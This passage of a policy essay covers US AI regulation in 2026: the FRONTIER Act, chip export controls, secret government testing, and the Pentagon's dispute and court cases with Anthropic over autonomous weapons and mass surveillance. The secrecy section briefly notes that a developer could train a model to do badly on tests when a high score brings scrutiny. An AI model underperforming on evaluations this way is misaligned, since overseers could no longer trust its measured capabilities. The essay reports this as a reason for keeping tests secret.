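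The safety plans and incident reports in the FRONTIER Act and the state laws cost little and don't require anyone to wait for approval, so the argument about China is weak against them. It is much stronger against a licensing system.

Some safety duties also protect the lead. A laboratory that steals a model's weights catches up in an afternoon, and the FRONTIER Act would make large developers explain how they guard unreleased weights. Nor are American companies alone in giving up some capability for safety. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, which cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in October. (The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one is still far better at hacking, and anyone can now download it.)

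### The chip controls in the defence bill

Congress can protect the US lead more directly by limiting the chips China can buy. The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 includes language from three export-control bills (the AI Overwatch Act, the Match Act and the Chip Security Act), according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026).

The AI Overwatch Act, the most important of these bills, would stop Nvidia and other chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Officials currently allow some sales of the H200, which is one generation older, case by case. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. That would help against smuggling, and the government is already investigating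 the alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to China.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the provisions, according to Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*. Nvidia has long argued that a ban pushes Chinese customers towards Chinese chipmakers and costs American firms revenue that pays for research. China's government also objected, calling the controls a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to add them in July (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The lobbying seems to have failed after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a hearing. Members of both parties questioned whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with export law, and their criticism helped build support for the package, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on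 fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip controls are much more likely to become law than any of the frontier safety bills.

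Nvidia's argument has some force over the long run, because a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market. But training a frontier model in the next 18 months depends on the chips available now. If a lead of a few months is vital, chip controls are likely to affect it far more than a rule about incident reports would.

### What secret testing gains and loses

The government's secret benchmark and unpublished August framework could influence how companies develop AI (Tucker, 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*).

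Some of this secrecy has sound reasons. A developer that knows the test questions can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if a high score brings extra scrutiny. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon has to cover the hardest steps, so publishing it would show an attacker what to work on.

Secret expertise can make the public safer even when the public cannot tell. In the 1970s, IBM designed an encryption standard called DES with some help from the National Security Agency (NSA), but didn't explain parts of the design. Many researchers suspected a hidden weakness. Around 1990, academics published a powerful new method of breaking codes and found that DES resisted it unusually well. IBM's designers had known about the method since the 1970s and kept it secret at the NSA's request.

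Keeping software flaws secret for national security can put the public at risk. For years the NSA hid a flaw in Windows so it could use it for spying. Someone obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a fix by then, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

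The director of the NSA now decides which models count as "covered" under Trump's June order. A model that is very good at hacking will find flaws like the one in Windows while officials are testing it. The NSA would then have reason both to report each flaw to the software's maker and to keep the most useful ones for itself, and outsiders couldn't tell which it had done.

Secrecy also makes ordinary mistakes and favoritism harder to catch. If a benchmark contains a faulty question, no independent researcher will notice, and a company with a surprising score may not learn enough to dispute it. If officials were lenient with a company that had pleased the president, outsiders could not show it.

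### The two uses Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

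That autumn the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them. It refused to allow two uses:

- *Lethal autonomous warfare.* Anthropic said that Claude could not yet do this reliably enough, given what a mistake could cost.
- *Mass surveillance of Americans.* It said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

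The second objection shows that "lawful" covers more than it might seem to. The police generally need a warrant to get months of someone's location records from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. A person could study only a few of those records, while an AI model could combine millions of them into profiles of almost everyone.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

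Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

The formal designation followed in early March, in two letters that relied on different laws. Anthropic had to bring two cases because each law has its own route to court, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* explains.

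### Two laws and two rulings

In the California case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which declined in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026)). The department reviewed that designation and reaffirmed it in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026). The court upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

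| | California ruling, 27 August | Appeals ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | A defence procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there a supply-chain risk? | No; the law is about covert sabotage, and Anthropic stated its terms openly | Yes; restrictions built into Claude might stop it from working as the military needed |
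| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for criticising it | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | Designation and wider bans blocked | Designation upheld |

The difference between "an adversary" in the first law and "any person" in the second explains part of the disagreement. The second law makes it easier to call an American supplier a risk, and it also covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" how a system works. The judges also read similar facts differently.

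The appeals court said that Claude's restrictions had repeatedly stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin found that in one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem when it found out. The appeals court also relied on a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Lin noted that Amodei had told the department, before it acted, that Anthropic did not object to that use.

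Lin's ruling is particularly damaging to the Pentagon's first explanation, given in a memorandum, that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a battle. Anthropic gave evidence that it can't alter, shut down or even see a model once the department is running it. The government didn't rebut this, but argued that a future version might be sabotaged before delivery. Two days after signing the memorandum, the official who wrote it emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close".

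The appeals judges were more worried about unpredictability. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The description is fair, but it applies equally to the models of Anthropic's competitors.

The Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work on them, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

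On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a prediction, but the conflict with Lin's ruling gives the judges another reason to rehear this one.

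### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The case for the Pentagon begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they can't remove Anthropic's chief executive. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work. According to the official who wrote the memorandum, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Nobody would want an officer under missile attack to be waiting on the phone for a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. (Thayer's America First Policy Institute is close to the administration, and he also submitted a brief on the government's side of the appeal.)

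Anthropic responds that a manufacturer may decline to sell a product for work the product can't do safely. Its engineers know how Claude fails, and it told the Pentagon that it had based the two limits on that knowledge. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier. Hegseth said that he had many other suppliers.

The Pentagon shouldn't have to buy a model whose limits it can't accept, and Lin agreed that it was free to choose another. It could have ended the contract and explained why. It went much further and tried to stop thousands of private companies from dealing with Anthropic at all, which Anthropic estimated would have cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. A punishment on that scale gives every other developer reason to expect the same if it objects.

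The appeals ruling also creates a problem for safety law. Every responsible developer builds restrictions into its models, and the FRONTIER Act assumes that developers will use measures like these to reduce catastrophic risk. If built-in restrictions can make a company a supply-chain risk, one department could penalise a developer for precautions that another expects. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, objects that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Congress could limit the term to hidden sabotage and exclude openly disclosed safeguards.

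### What the FRONTIER Act leaves out

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. That definition determines what a developer's safety plan must cover, what a verifier assesses and when the Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order. If the military lawfully used a frontier model to choose bombing targets, the developer would not have to treat the resulting deaths, however many, as a catastrophic risk.

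Some exclusion is necessary because weapons are meant to kill, and a strike on an enemy base could easily cause more than 50 deaths. Without one, a verifier would have to decide whether the benefits of a war outweighed its casualties, and a Commerce Department official might be able to suspend a system during the war.

But the exclusion's wording covers more than deliberate strikes. Under the law of war, a mistaken attack on civilians isn't necessarily unlawful if the attackers took reasonable precautions, so an accident caused by a faulty model could be excluded too. It is less clear whether a model that did something no official had ordered would be carrying out an activity "of the Federal Government."

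The developer's duty to report a loss of control has no such exception, so it could apply to a model on a military network. But a developer can't report incidents it doesn't see, and Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude. A better version would exclude the intended effects of lawful operations but still cover malfunctions, and would send the reports to people with security clearances.

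### The rules for military and intelligence AI

The White House's rules for agencies' use of AI exempt national security systems, so military AI is subject to older, more general rules. The law of war requires forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions and avoid attacks expected to cause excessive harm to civilians. These duties apply to the people who use a weapon, whatever software it contains.

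The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it revised in 2023. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it fields them. The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in an urgent case, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

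The Fourth Amendment and surveillance statutes limit how intelligence agencies collect information about Americans. These laws place far fewer limits on what an agency may do with an AI model once it has the data. In 2024 the Biden White House issued a framework that barred some uses of AI in national security, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, but a president can replace that framework without a vote in Congress.

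Congress addressed AGI by name in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must study the technologies that could lead to AGI, what rival countries are doing, and how the department should adopt and control such systems. The act sets no limit on what the department may build or use, but the committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, just as a new Congress decides what to do about AI.

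### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

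The deaths are well established, but AI's role in them is unclear. Press reports citing American officials attribute them to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, which is plausible because Hegseth had given the military up to six months to stop using Claude. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

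A bad target can come from an old database with no AI involved, but the pace of targeting is still a fair reason to question the final human decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from that average how long anyone spent on the school, because planners probably chose many of the targets long before the war and many people would have shared the work. Still, the pace shows why "a human decides" is a weak assurance without records of what that person saw and how much time they had.

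If the model did contribute, the FRONTIER Act would probably not have changed anything. The exclusion would cover the strike if it was lawful, and Anthropic could not have reported an error it had no way to see.

### Which conflicts could better drafting ease?

The conflict over secrecy is partly unnecessary. Officials could keep the test questions and detailed results classified and still publish a short summary for each model without helping anyone build a weapon. The summary could give the subjects tested, how long officials had to test the model, whether it exceeded the risk threshold, and what the developer did in response.

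Congress could require at least one team of outside assessors to hold security clearances, review the classified tests and report on whether they were sound. As a precedent, the secret court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance has been able since 2015 to appoint cleared outsiders to argue against the government's position. The assessors' independence would need legal protection. In January 2025 Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog whose members hold security clearances, and left it with too few members to do much of its work.

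Reports to Congress would suit military accidents. A 2017 law required the Pentagon to report every year on civilian deaths in its operations. Congress could also require it to state whether AI helped to select the target in each case, how old the underlying intelligence was and who approved the strike. A classified version could go to the armed services committees within weeks, with a public summary later. Under such a requirement, the Pentagon would have had a legal duty to answer the central questions about Minab months ago.

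Speed and caution conflict only when a rule makes a developer wait. Congress could limit the harm from the delay by setting a firm deadline for each review and by letting banks and power companies use a new model to defend their systems while testers finish their work.

People who want autonomous weapons and people who think no machine should decide to kill will disagree however a law is worded, so the law can only settle who makes the choice. At present, a Defense Secretary and a chief executive make it in a contract negotiation, and either may leave the job within a year. Congress could vote on the two uses that Anthropic refused. If it allowed them, the Pentagon could buy from a willing supplier. A ban would stop the Pentagon from seeking these uses, so suppliers would not have to refuse them.
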